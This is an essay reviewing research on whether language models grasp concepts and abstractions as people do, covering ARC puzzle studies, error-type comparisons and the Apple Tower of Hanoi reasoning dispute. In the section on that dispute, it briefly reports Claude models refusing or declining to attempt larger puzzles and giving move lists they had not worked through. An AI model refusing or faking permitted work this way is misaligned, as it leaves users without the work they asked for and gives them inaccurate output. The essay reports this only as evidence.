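Mancoridis and colleagues tried a longer exam, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications. They then checked whether the model got all ten of a further set of questions about the concept right. Longer exams helped only modestly, but the criterion is demanding, since a solver who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

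### Models that disagree with themselves

If the models held consistent but odd interpretations, a longer exam could eventually catch them. Inconsistency is harder to deal with, and Mancoridis and colleagues tested for it separately. They asked nine models for true and false examples of each concept, and then, in a new conversation, asked the same model whether each of its examples fitted. GPT-4o's second answer conflicted with its first 32% of the time and Claude 3.5's about 30%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with themselves only about 2% of the time. (These figures also undo a doubling.)

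The reasoning models had no such advantage in a second automatic test. Each model answered a question from a standard multiple-choice benchmark. If it was right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and graded its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time overall, 25% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, and 19% of the time for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own wrong answer. But the result could also overstate misunderstanding, because a model can fail to insert a requested mistake even if it understands the concept.

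Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), who also worked on the earlier study of coloured grids and stated rules, have since applied the same approach to newer models in *PotARCin*. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They tested whether a model could use the same rule in five other ways: writing it as a program, judging whether five new pairs follow it, making a new pair, repairing a broken pair, and working backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

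The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles to test three proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two others, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. The proprietary models solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the usual way. The five models succeeded in all five other uses on 21–58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 points below their ordinary scores. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five on only 1–8%. They often contradicted their own rule, even when they had written it down correctly.

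Much of a gap like this can come from arithmetic. A solver who gets each of five uses right 85% of the time, independently, passes all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Beger and colleagues therefore report this product for each model alongside its actual score. They also ran everything twice, which helps separate slips from misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both, so about a fifth of its successes in either run were failures in the other, and those look like slips. But it failed 173 puzzles both times, about four-fifths of its failures in either run, and a fixed misunderstanding may well explain many of those.

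These results have two limitations. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings to save money, so the models might do better at higher settings. They also did not test people on the five uses. They showed each new puzzle to two or three team members and kept it if at least one of them could solve it in the ordinary way. This shows that a person can solve the puzzle, but not that people who solve it can also run its rule backwards.

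### Comparing wrong answers

The potemkin tests assume that models and people misunderstand in different ways. To check this, researchers have to compare wrong answers from both. So far, the comparisons mostly use models from 2022 to 2024.

Musker and colleagues tested 194 people, mostly Brown University undergraduates, and several models on puzzles that link words to strings of letters. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c, because an oval is to a circle roughly as a rectangle is to a square. On these standard puzzles, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B did not score significantly worse than people.

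In one control version, adding an irrelevant line ("pillow" goes with A P) lowered the match with the expected answers by about 25 points for people and for all three models. In another, shuffling the order of the lines hurt the models much more than people. The largest difference appeared when the words were unrelated, as in banana, fireplace, bean and plug. The right answer is still clear from the letters alone, but people fell by about 15 points from their score on the standard puzzles, while Claude 3 fell by about 50 and GPT-4 by 60. GPT-4 solved the letter patterns about as well as people when there were no words, so it seems that people noticed the words were useless and ignored them, and GPT-4 didn't.

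The human results in this last comparison come from only eight students who solved the puzzles with unrelated words and six others who solved a version that also shuffled the lines. Everyone who took one of the quizzes got a perfect score, which Musker and colleagues attribute to chance. The gap is too large for the small sample to explain, but its size is uncertain.

In the same experiment, Musker and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type (percent of each solver's errors):

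| Solver | Copied a string from the question | Right characters, wrong order | Wrong mix of characters from the question | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2 | 2.0 | 55.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.9 | 3.1 | 50.2 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.6 | 4.5 | 27.6 | 64.3 |

GPT-4's errors look much like people's. Only 6% of them would have to change type to match the human distribution, compared with 44% of Claude's. Yet Claude's scores were often closer to people's. On a harder version of the puzzles that nobody could solve from the letters alone, Claude and people both got about 70%, and GPT-4 got about 35%. In a second set of puzzles, where the number of symbols might depend on how many legs an animal has, Claude again matched people throughout, while GPT-4 failed the ones that required counting. So a model can make humanlike errors without getting humanlike scores, and vice versa.

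Lewis and Mitchell sorted wrong answers to their letter-string puzzles in a similar way. They judged by hand 184 wrong answers from people and about 150 from each of two models (percent of each solver's errors):

| Solver | Fits another valid rule | Applies a rule that doesn't fit the example | Related to the puzzle, no clear rule | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.6 | 14.7 | 34.2 | 12.5 |
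| GPT-4 | 22.0 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3 | 5.8 | 31.0 | 55.5 | 7.7 |

An answer in the first column, such as i j k e instead of i j k m, counts as wrong only because the researchers preferred a different rule. GPT-4 found literal rules like the one behind i j k e, as people did, but people also found more inventive ones. When one letter in a puzzle was out of place, some people counted how many steps it had moved in the alphabet and moved a letter in the new string by the same number. The clearest difference is in the second column. People who misapplied a rule mostly used a real rule from the experiment in the wrong place, such as adding a letter instead of changing the last one. The models reversed the string, repeated it, or went back to the ordinary alphabet, which very few people did.

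Lewis and Mitchell call this analysis preliminary. They took up to five wrong answers from each model for each kind of puzzle and alphabet, so a kind of puzzle the model rarely missed can count as much as one it often missed. The percentages therefore show the variety of mistakes better than how often each occurs.

Webb and colleagues reached a different result when GPT-4 could write and run code. In that setting, 38% of its errors followed another valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors. But the human figure comes from Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study, not from the people Webb and colleagues tested. Webb and colleagues also concede that writing code is not a humanlike way to solve these puzzles, so a similar share of such errors can come from a very different method.

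Newer models may make some of the same mistakes as people. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that every model tested failed to catch the same 69 falsified definitions, most of which left out part of the correct definition. One described a conversational system but didn't say that the interaction is between a user and the system. The researchers think people would find such omissions hard to spot too. Claude Opus 4.6 approved one incomplete definition while supplying the missing part in its own reasoning, just as people overlook a missing word by filling it in. But nobody asked people to judge these definitions, so the resemblance is only a guess.

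### Do they miss the same items?

People and models can make similar shares of each type of error and still fail on different puzzles. *Error consistency* measures the extent to which two solvers get the same items right and wrong, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

Suppose that a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 items (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 90, the consistency is

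(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that they miss exactly the same items. It can also be negative, if each tends to fail where the other succeeds.

This is a stricter comparison than a table of error types, and the analogy studies above don't make it. It also needs a human benchmark, because two people don't miss exactly the same items. If two people typically reach 0.4 with each other, a model that reaches 0.4 with people is as humanlike as possible on this measure. ARC would be a good place to try this comparison, because an earlier study collected people's wrong grids for 374 of the 400 training puzzles, with an average of more than eight per puzzle. Beger and colleagues used these grids to make decoys.

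### What a match or mismatch would mean

A model that makes the same mistakes as people, item by item, might have learned them from text that people wrote. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so Musker and colleagues expect model outputs to keep moving toward human responses. A model could choose the wrong cards in the Wason task because people on the internet choose them, without having the weakness that leads people to choose them. The best way to guard against this is to use items that are almost certainly not in the training data.

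This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer that the model reasons as people do, but much less of a problem for the potemkin argument. If a model has picked up people's misreadings and no others, an exam that catches those misreadings also works for the model, wherever the misreadings came from.

A model that makes different mistakes from people may still have the ability being tested. Many computers add 0.1 and 0.2 and get 0.30000000000000004, a mistake no person would make, because they store decimals in binary and have to round them. We don't conclude that computers can't add. But we trust a calculator because engineers know how it works and have tested it on the sums it is for, not because it passed a school arithmetic test. If a child gets 20 sums right, we expect the child to know how many apples are left when someone eats three. We can't infer this about a calculator from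 the same 20 sums, which is what Mancoridis and colleagues mean when they say that an exam for people may not be valid for a machine.

Many human mistakes also have little to do with the ability being tested. In one version of Musker and colleagues' puzzles, people added an arrow or part of one to about 10% of their answers, apparently because they mistook the separator on the page for part of the pattern. Seven of the eleven answers with this mistake came from people who had avoided it on their three earlier puzzles. A model should not be required to make the same mistake. When a puzzle depended on two properties instead of one, such as a relative's sex and generation, the share of people's answers that matched the expected ones fell from about 70% to 40%, while the models' share did not fall. If people did worse because of limited memory or attention, then a model that doesn't do worse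 is better at the task. Only mistakes about the rule itself help show whether a solver understands it, and most published error counts include both these mistakes and slips.

Whether a model's errors must match people's depends on the conclusion you want to draw. To treat a model's bar exam score like a law graduate's, you need the exam to catch the model's misunderstandings. Matching errors would be good evidence that it does, and so would a new exam written around the mistakes that models are known to make. To use a model to explain how people think, you need matching errors, including in the control versions. Musker and colleagues make this distinction. They think that language models show one way analogy *could* arise from general learning, but that even the best models they tested are unlikely to show how it works in people.

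If the claim is only that a model can do a certain task, its errors don't have to look human. You can test the task directly on a large and varied sample of the cases you care about and count the failures. Musker and colleagues say that whether to call this "competence" when the method is unlike ours depends on researchers' goals, and that no experiment can answer it. An experiment can show whether the model does the task, but the potemkin results suggest that asking for a correct definition of a concept is a poor substitute for having the model classify, write and edit examples of it.

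## Can a model match human accuracy without using the same abstractions?

At least one model has matched human accuracy on a set of puzzles while describing noticeably different rules. In 2025, Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on 480 coloured-grid puzzles. It got 77.1% of the grids right, against 73% for people. The researchers also read the rule o3 wrote for each puzzle. For more than a quarter of its correct grids, the rule either missed the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind or was wrong.

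The odd rules o3 uses count against it by the humanlike-mechanism standard, but they count against it as a general reasoner only if they also fail on new cases, which is a separate question.

### The puzzles and the written rules

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. Each puzzle follows the ARC format, with a few example pairs and a new grid to complete. The set covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 puzzles. The designers meant them to be easy for people.

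Models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit per colour, or as a picture. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The people, recruited online for the 2023 study, saw pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool. All solvers had one attempt, and a grid counted only if every cell was right. These are the accuracies in percent, with the models at a medium reasoning setting:

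| Solver | Text | Text, with code | Pictures | Pictures, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

Claude's text score partly reflects formatting errors. It would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted grids with stray brackets or commas, while o3's and Gemini's scores would not have changed.

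The researchers sorted everyone's written rules into three classes: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted all the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, which is reasonable for this kind of judgment.

### Two shapes to remove

In one puzzle, each grid contains several shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. A participant and Claude both wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example because the top and bottom shapes happen to come first in that order.

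Here is an invented grid on which both rules work. It has four shapes, listed from top to bottom.

| Shape | Cells | Usual colour number | Number after swapping blue and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Green | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grey | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With the usual numbers, the three small shapes sort as blue (1), red (2) and green (3). Gemini's rule removes blue and red, which are also the top and bottom shapes. If you swap blue's and green's numbers, the order becomes green, red, blue. Gemini's rule now removes green and red and leaves the top shape. The numbers are only labels, so the picture hasn't changed and "remove the top and bottom shapes" still gives the right answer.

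Gemini's real rule produced the wrong grid on the puzzle's own test, even without a swap. But a bad rule can also give the right answer by chance. In another puzzle, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the middle colour. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-smallest number, which gave the right answer.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

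These are the rules that came with correct grids, when the models worked from text and could run code (percent of each solver's correct grids):

| Solver | Intended rule | Fits the examples, unintended | Doesn't fit the examples | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

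The middle two columns add up to about 27% for o3 and 7% for people, the figures Beger and colleagues emphasize. The 27% comes from the run in which o3 scored 75.6%. In the run without code, where o3 scored 77.1%, the total was about 32%.

The last column makes the comparison with people much less certain. Nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing, unresponsive or too unclear to judge. Of the rest, 9% were unintended or wrong. If all the people whose rules couldn't be judged had used a shortcut, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, since someone who draws the right grid and then types a careless explanation has probably seen the obvious rule. But o3 always wrote a rule that the raters could classify and people often didn't, so the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

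The 2023 study also kept no rules from people whose grids were wrong. Nobody knows how often people try a shortcut and fail.

The difference in format may matter even more. People looked at shapes while the models read digits, and anyone given a page of digits may start to notice which numbers are larger. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier claims of humanlike reasoning in models rested on the same text format, and that they dispute only the inference from a high score to humanlike reasoning. This is a fair reply, but we still can't tell from the study how much of the difference comes from the solver and how much from the digits.

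The same problem affects a second analysis, a count of the words in the rules. People's rules more often contained words like "shape" and "square", and the models' rules words like "cell", "row" and "value". You would expect some of that difference whenever one person describes a picture and another describes a table of numbers.

A solver may also have found its answer without using the rule it states. The researchers checked whether each grid followed from the rule that came with it, and for o3 working from text it did in 98% of cases. But o3, like a person, could have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to match.

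A model also doesn't have one fixed rule for each puzzle. The researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times on each model, without code. Overall accuracy and the overall mix of rules hardly changed, but the model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. The abstraction that o3 uses for a given puzzle therefore often depends on the run.

### When the rule is better than the grid

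With pictures, by contrast, accuracy understates how often the models found the intended rule. When o3 could run code, it drew 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini drew 5.8% correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often found the rule but then got the size of the grid wrong or put a shape one cell off. About half of o3's answers to picture puzzles contained a perceptual error like this.

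Accuracy alone would therefore make o3 look worse at finding the rule than it was. This is a clear case of an auxiliary demand, since understanding "above and below" doesn't require drawing a grid of exactly the right size. But pictures also made the rules harder to find. o3 stated the intended rule more often when it worked from text, for 57% of the puzzles.

### Did the unintended rules work?

The main objection to judging models by whether their rules are humanlike is that doing so is mechanistic chauvinism, which is what Millière and Rathkopf call marking a model down just because its method differs from the human one. They ask only that the method extend to new cases, which a table of memorized sums does not.

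Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a place to start looking, but they object to making it a condition, because then no experiment could find an ability that works differently from ours. This is their reply to the argument that human thinking is the only sensible yardstick because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from text that people wrote.

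Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules incorrect, but they do say that the models' rules rely on less generalizable features, and a claim like that needs evidence that the rules fail on new cases. Their published percentages supply some. Here is how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid, worked out from those percentages for text puzzles with code:

| Rule the model wrote | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
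|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 of 275 (96%) | 210 of 221 (95%) | 212 of 276 (77%) |
| Fits the examples, unintended | 76 of 137 (55%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 23 of 65 (35%) | 23 of 147 (16%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

o3 almost always got the next grid right when it found the intended rule, but got it wrong almost half the time when it found a different rule that fitted all the examples. The unintended rules were therefore much less general on average for all three models. No one could make this comparison for people, because their wrong grids came without rules.

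Some of the gap may come from the puzzles, since unintended rules were most common on hard concepts such as shapes stacked on top of each other. But harder grids can't explain much of the gap, because o3's grids nearly always followed from its stated rules.

The averages also combine rules of very different quality. For a puzzle about objects inside and outside a container, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers class this as a stand-in for the concept of containment, but a clear path to the edge is a good definition of "outside", and many computer programs use it. The rule as written would fail on a thick magenta shape, whose inner cells touch no black, but that would be easy to fix. Claude picked out the bottom shape in a stack by finding the colour that fills the least of its bounding box. This works on the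 puzzle's examples and all its test grids, but it would fail if a higher shape filled less of its box.

So a rule can be humanlike or not, and separately it can be general or not:

| | Works on new cases | Fails on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | Remove the top and bottom shapes | Accept an argument because its conclusion is believable |
| Not humanlike | Call a cell "outside" if a path leads from it to the edge | Sort shapes by size, then by colour number |

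People's own habits sometimes fail to generalize, as their mistakes on syllogisms show, so a model that copied them faithfully would fail there too (the top right cell).

### Choosing grids on which the rules disagree

You can tell a general rule from a shortcut by testing the model on a case where the two give different answers. If the only example is that 2 becomes 4, the rule might be to double the number, square it or add two. Testing the model on 2 again can't distinguish these rules, but for 3 they give 6, 9 and 5. In the puzzle about top and bottom shapes, swapping the colour numbers separates the rule from the shortcut in the same way.

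Beger and colleagues ran a rough version of this test on a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits.

Replacing the digits with symbols changed more than the order of the labels, though. Rows of punctuation may be harder for a model to read, and these puzzles have been public for years, so GPT-5.2 may have seen some of them with the usual digits. A better control would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. If accuracy fell as much, unfamiliar characters couldn't be the reason. To tell number shortcuts from memory, the researchers would also need new puzzles.

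In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues test the model's rule more thoroughly by having the model write it as a program. A program can run on thousands of new grids, so nobody has to guess what the model meant. They took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed in all five of the benchmark's uses, and running its programs on up to 10,000 further grids changed none of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 had found general rules, but it didn't apply them reliably. When they repeated the other uses ten times with fresh material, it failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

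Even then, you have to decide how broadly a rule should apply. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells by three, each row has one grey cell, and its position determines the row's new colour. Another research team's program for this puzzle also produces wider grids, divided into three zones. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on broader versions of puzzles like this one, only about 3% passed. They don't count this as a failure by the models, since nothing in the examples suggests wider grids. A fair test varies features that the examples show to be irrelevant, such as the numbers that represent the colours, but not features that the examples give no evidence about.

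### Ten test grids instead of one

A single test grid is a weak check, because a shortcut that works on half of all grids has a 50% chance of passing. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore built a program that writes new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a scene, a way of choosing objects and something to do to them, such as recolouring whatever is inside a container. They made 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids, then checked them all by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

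The study tested models that anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It did well at finding the centre (83%) but badly at counting (33%) and at judging whether things are the same or different (36%). It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

On about 70% of the tasks, the model solved some grids and missed others. It may have used a shortcut that works only on some grids, or it may have had the right rule but made mistakes applying it. As with the repeated runs of *PotARCin*, you could tell these apart by checking whether the model misses the same grids on every run. Mondorf and colleagues ran each model three times, so they may already have the data.

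Three examples may also be too few to determine the rule. The researchers trained a small network called VARC on these examples, and it got 17.6% of the grids right. With 24 examples per task, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids for 58% of the tasks. That is more than any of the language models managed, although they saw only three examples per task.

The study's main results don't include human accuracy. Someone other than the designers could name the intended concept for 97% of the tasks, so a person can recognize the concepts. But we don't know how many people would solve all ten grids, so we can't use the 23% figure to judge human parity.

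### What the same outputs can't tell you

If a model passed every test anyone could think of, its rule would be general for all practical purposes, and the argument over shortcuts would be settled. It would still be unclear whether the model works as people do, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as the two ways of adding in base 9 do. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*.

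Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, apply this argument to Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues answer that a model trained to match people's choices will naturally do so, and that the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. They use the term *ascription fallacy* for explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people.

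In an experiment on a standard decision task, some other language models that were given a description of the task but no training on human choices predicted people's decisions about as well as Centaur did. Predicting the choices is therefore too easy to count as proof of humanlike mechanisms, though Centaur may still have them.

Behaviour can still reveal a difference if you change the conditions. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound. Without any context, the ratings of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, closely matched people's (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order). When a picture came before each sentence, the model's ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale, but people's hardly did. The researchers suspect that people ignore the picture, while it interferes with the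 model's processing of the sentence.

Da Pelo and colleagues score how humanlike a system is by combining three measures. Half the weight goes to the share of a psychological theory's mechanisms that the system contains. The rest goes to the range of things the system can do and how well its accuracy, errors and speed match people's. A system that did everything a person does, with identical errors at identical speed, but contained none of the mechanisms would score about 0.5 out of 1. The accuracy measure also penalizes a system equally for beating people by 20 points and for trailing them by 20. That makes sense for judging a theory of the mind but would be absurd for judging how good the system is.

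Any such score also depends on the level of detail at which you compare the model with people. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Only a person would count as humanlike if every detail had to match, but a lookup table might count if you compared only outputs. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that any usable standard lies between these extremes. Anyone who says that a model "doesn't reason like us" should therefore specify the level of detail they mean.

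### Looking inside the models

If a model's outputs can't show how it solves a task, the remaining option is to look inside the model. Mondorf and colleagues did this with their 1,600 tasks. As a model processes a puzzle, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists at the end of the third example, when the model had seen everything it needed to work out the rule, and compared them to see which tasks the model represents in similar ways.

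Their measure takes one task and two others, one of which shares a label with the first, such as "recolour" or "move". It asks how often the one with the shared label is closer. Guessing gives 50%. This table shows the results for the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where tasks with the same operation stood out most, and for VARC:

| What the tasks share | Qwen3.5-27B | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (recolour, remove, move) | 73.4 | 86.2 |
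| Concept (inside and outside, counting) | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Layout of the scene | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| How the rule chooses objects | 57.7 | 54.8 |

In Qwen's early layers, tasks with similar layouts were closest together, while in later layers the operation mattered most. This wasn't only because tasks with the same operation look alike. When the researchers compared only tasks with similar-looking grids, the figure for operations fell just slightly, to 71.6%. Qwen seems to represent something abstract, since it groups "recolour" tasks together across quite different scenes, but it isn't mainly the concept the designers had in mind.

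Nobody knows whether this differs from what people do, because Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask people to group the puzzles. People might well sort them into "recolour", "delete" and "move" before thinking of "inside and outside". Without a sorting experiment, which would be cheap to run, these results can't count for or against a humanlike mechanism.

A model with clear groups can also be bad at the puzzles. VARC had the clearest groups, and it solved fewer than one grid in five. The researchers say their evidence is only correlational. To show that a model uses these groups, they would have to change its internal numbers, for instance by moving a "recolour" task towards the "remove" group, and see whether it starts removing shapes. The test is needed because researchers can sometimes read a feature out of a network even when the network doesn't use it, as Millière and Rathkopf point out.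 Brain comparisons have a similar weakness. Centaur's internal representations became more like human brain activity after its training, but Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without that training can also show high similarity.

The clearest results come from networks small enough to analyze in detail, such as those trained to do addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. Researchers found in 2023 that one such network can contain several methods at once, some general and some only approximate. If large models are similar, the question of which abstraction a model uses may have more than one correct answer. That would also be consistent with o3's rules changing from run to run, though no one has looked inside o3 to check.

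### When human concepts are worth asking for

Beger and colleagues want systems that work with people to use human concepts, because such systems have to generalize as their users expect and give explanations people understand. They don't want every machine to think like a person, and they say that unfamiliar patterns can be just what scientists need, for example when a model predicts protein shapes.

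The first reason is the stronger one. If you ask a colleague to remove the top and bottom shapes from a set of diagrams, you expect the same result after someone changes the colours. With a system that sorts by colour number, you would have to foresee every change that could make it fail, and you usually can't, because its rule isn't one that would occur to you.

The argument from explanation requires that people be able to follow the model's rule, not that the model share our concepts. "A cell is outside if a path leads from it to the edge" is easy to understand and check, even for someone who has never thought of it that way. But for a puzzle that asks for one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure about shifting cells to the left and finding the shortest repeating unit in each row. It worked on every example, but you could check it only by running it on cases, as you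 would with any other program.

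## Should a model have to be more robust than people?

The robustness standard treats a language model like a payroll program, which you would test by running it on cases, regardless of whether a clerk would make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues compare the ideal learner, their benchmark for models, to physicists who use mathematics to predict what would happen in a universe very unlike ours.

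An ideal learner's accuracy wouldn't depend on how common a condition is, but GPT-4's did. When Wu and colleagues asked for chord fingerings on guitars with retuned strings, GPT-4 did best on a popular alternative called drop-D. On the other tunings, it generally did worse the further the tuning was from standard. Wu and colleagues also tested models on logic problems. Whether the premises are true in the real world shouldn't affect a solver that only deduces, but all four models did better when more of the premises were true.

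Wu and colleagues use unusual conditions, such as base-9 addition, to gauge how general a model's methods are, even if nobody needs to solve those problems in practice. They don't object to habits that work on familiar problems.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute over this standard began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

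| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
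| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple method. To move eight disks, you move the top seven to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the seven on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly every attempt with five disks, a little under 80% with seven, and almost none with eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and none with nine. On River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, typically making a mistake at the fourth of 11 moves.

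Shojaee and colleagues thought two other results were odd. The models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles than on medium-sized ones, although they had plenty of room left, and putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded, without testing any people, that these models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalize.

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

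Critics replied within days. The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits most of its writing to Claude Opus. It turned out to be a joke, as Marcus pointed out in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Shin (2025) had to correct a journal-club write-up that had treated it as serious research. The arguments still need checking one by one, because some of them are right.

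Some of the River Crossing puzzles in Shojaee and colleagues' original paper had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. They dropped these puzzles in the revised version. They point out that the models already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable, so the main result survives. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), other researchers avoided the problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

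Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long to write down. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the token limit, while a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 and exceeds it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models usually went wrong around move 40 or 50, so the limit can't explain the failures at that size.

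The researcher Lawrence Chan made a more serious reply in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post for which he reran the Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working through it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. A tester quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, a collection of replies, also found that models began refusing at around nine to eleven disks. This explains why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed with eight disks.

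Chan thinks the method in the prompt didn't help because the models already knew it and had trouble only with carrying it out. But when Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, supplying a method didn't help either. That method, however, is a search that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends. Following it by hand may be no easier than solving the puzzle, so this is a poor test of whether models can follow instructions.

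### Slips or a failure to reason?

A list of moves counts as correct only if every move is right. If each move is right with probability p, mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, then a list of n moves is correct with probability pⁿ. The table gives this probability in percent.

| Each step right | 20 steps | 127 steps (7 disks) | 255 steps (8 disks) | 1,023 steps (10 disks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
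| 95% | 36 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 82 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 98 | 88 | 77 | 36 |
| 99.99% | 99.8 | 99 | 97 | 90 |

DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate with eight disks is what you would expect from a solver that gets 99.3% of moves right. Such a solver would succeed with nine disks about 3% of the time, and the chance that 25 attempts would all fail is more than 40%. R1's fall from 18% to zero could therefore come from a small, constant error rate per move, with no special difficulty at nine disks.

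Other researchers reached a similar conclusion in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026). They asked models for progressively more of the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, and shuffled the disks' labels so that the models couldn't recite a stored solution. Accuracy collapsed on long lists of moves, as in the Apple study. The results fitted a formula for accumulating random errors, which the researchers take as evidence that reasoning had not failed.

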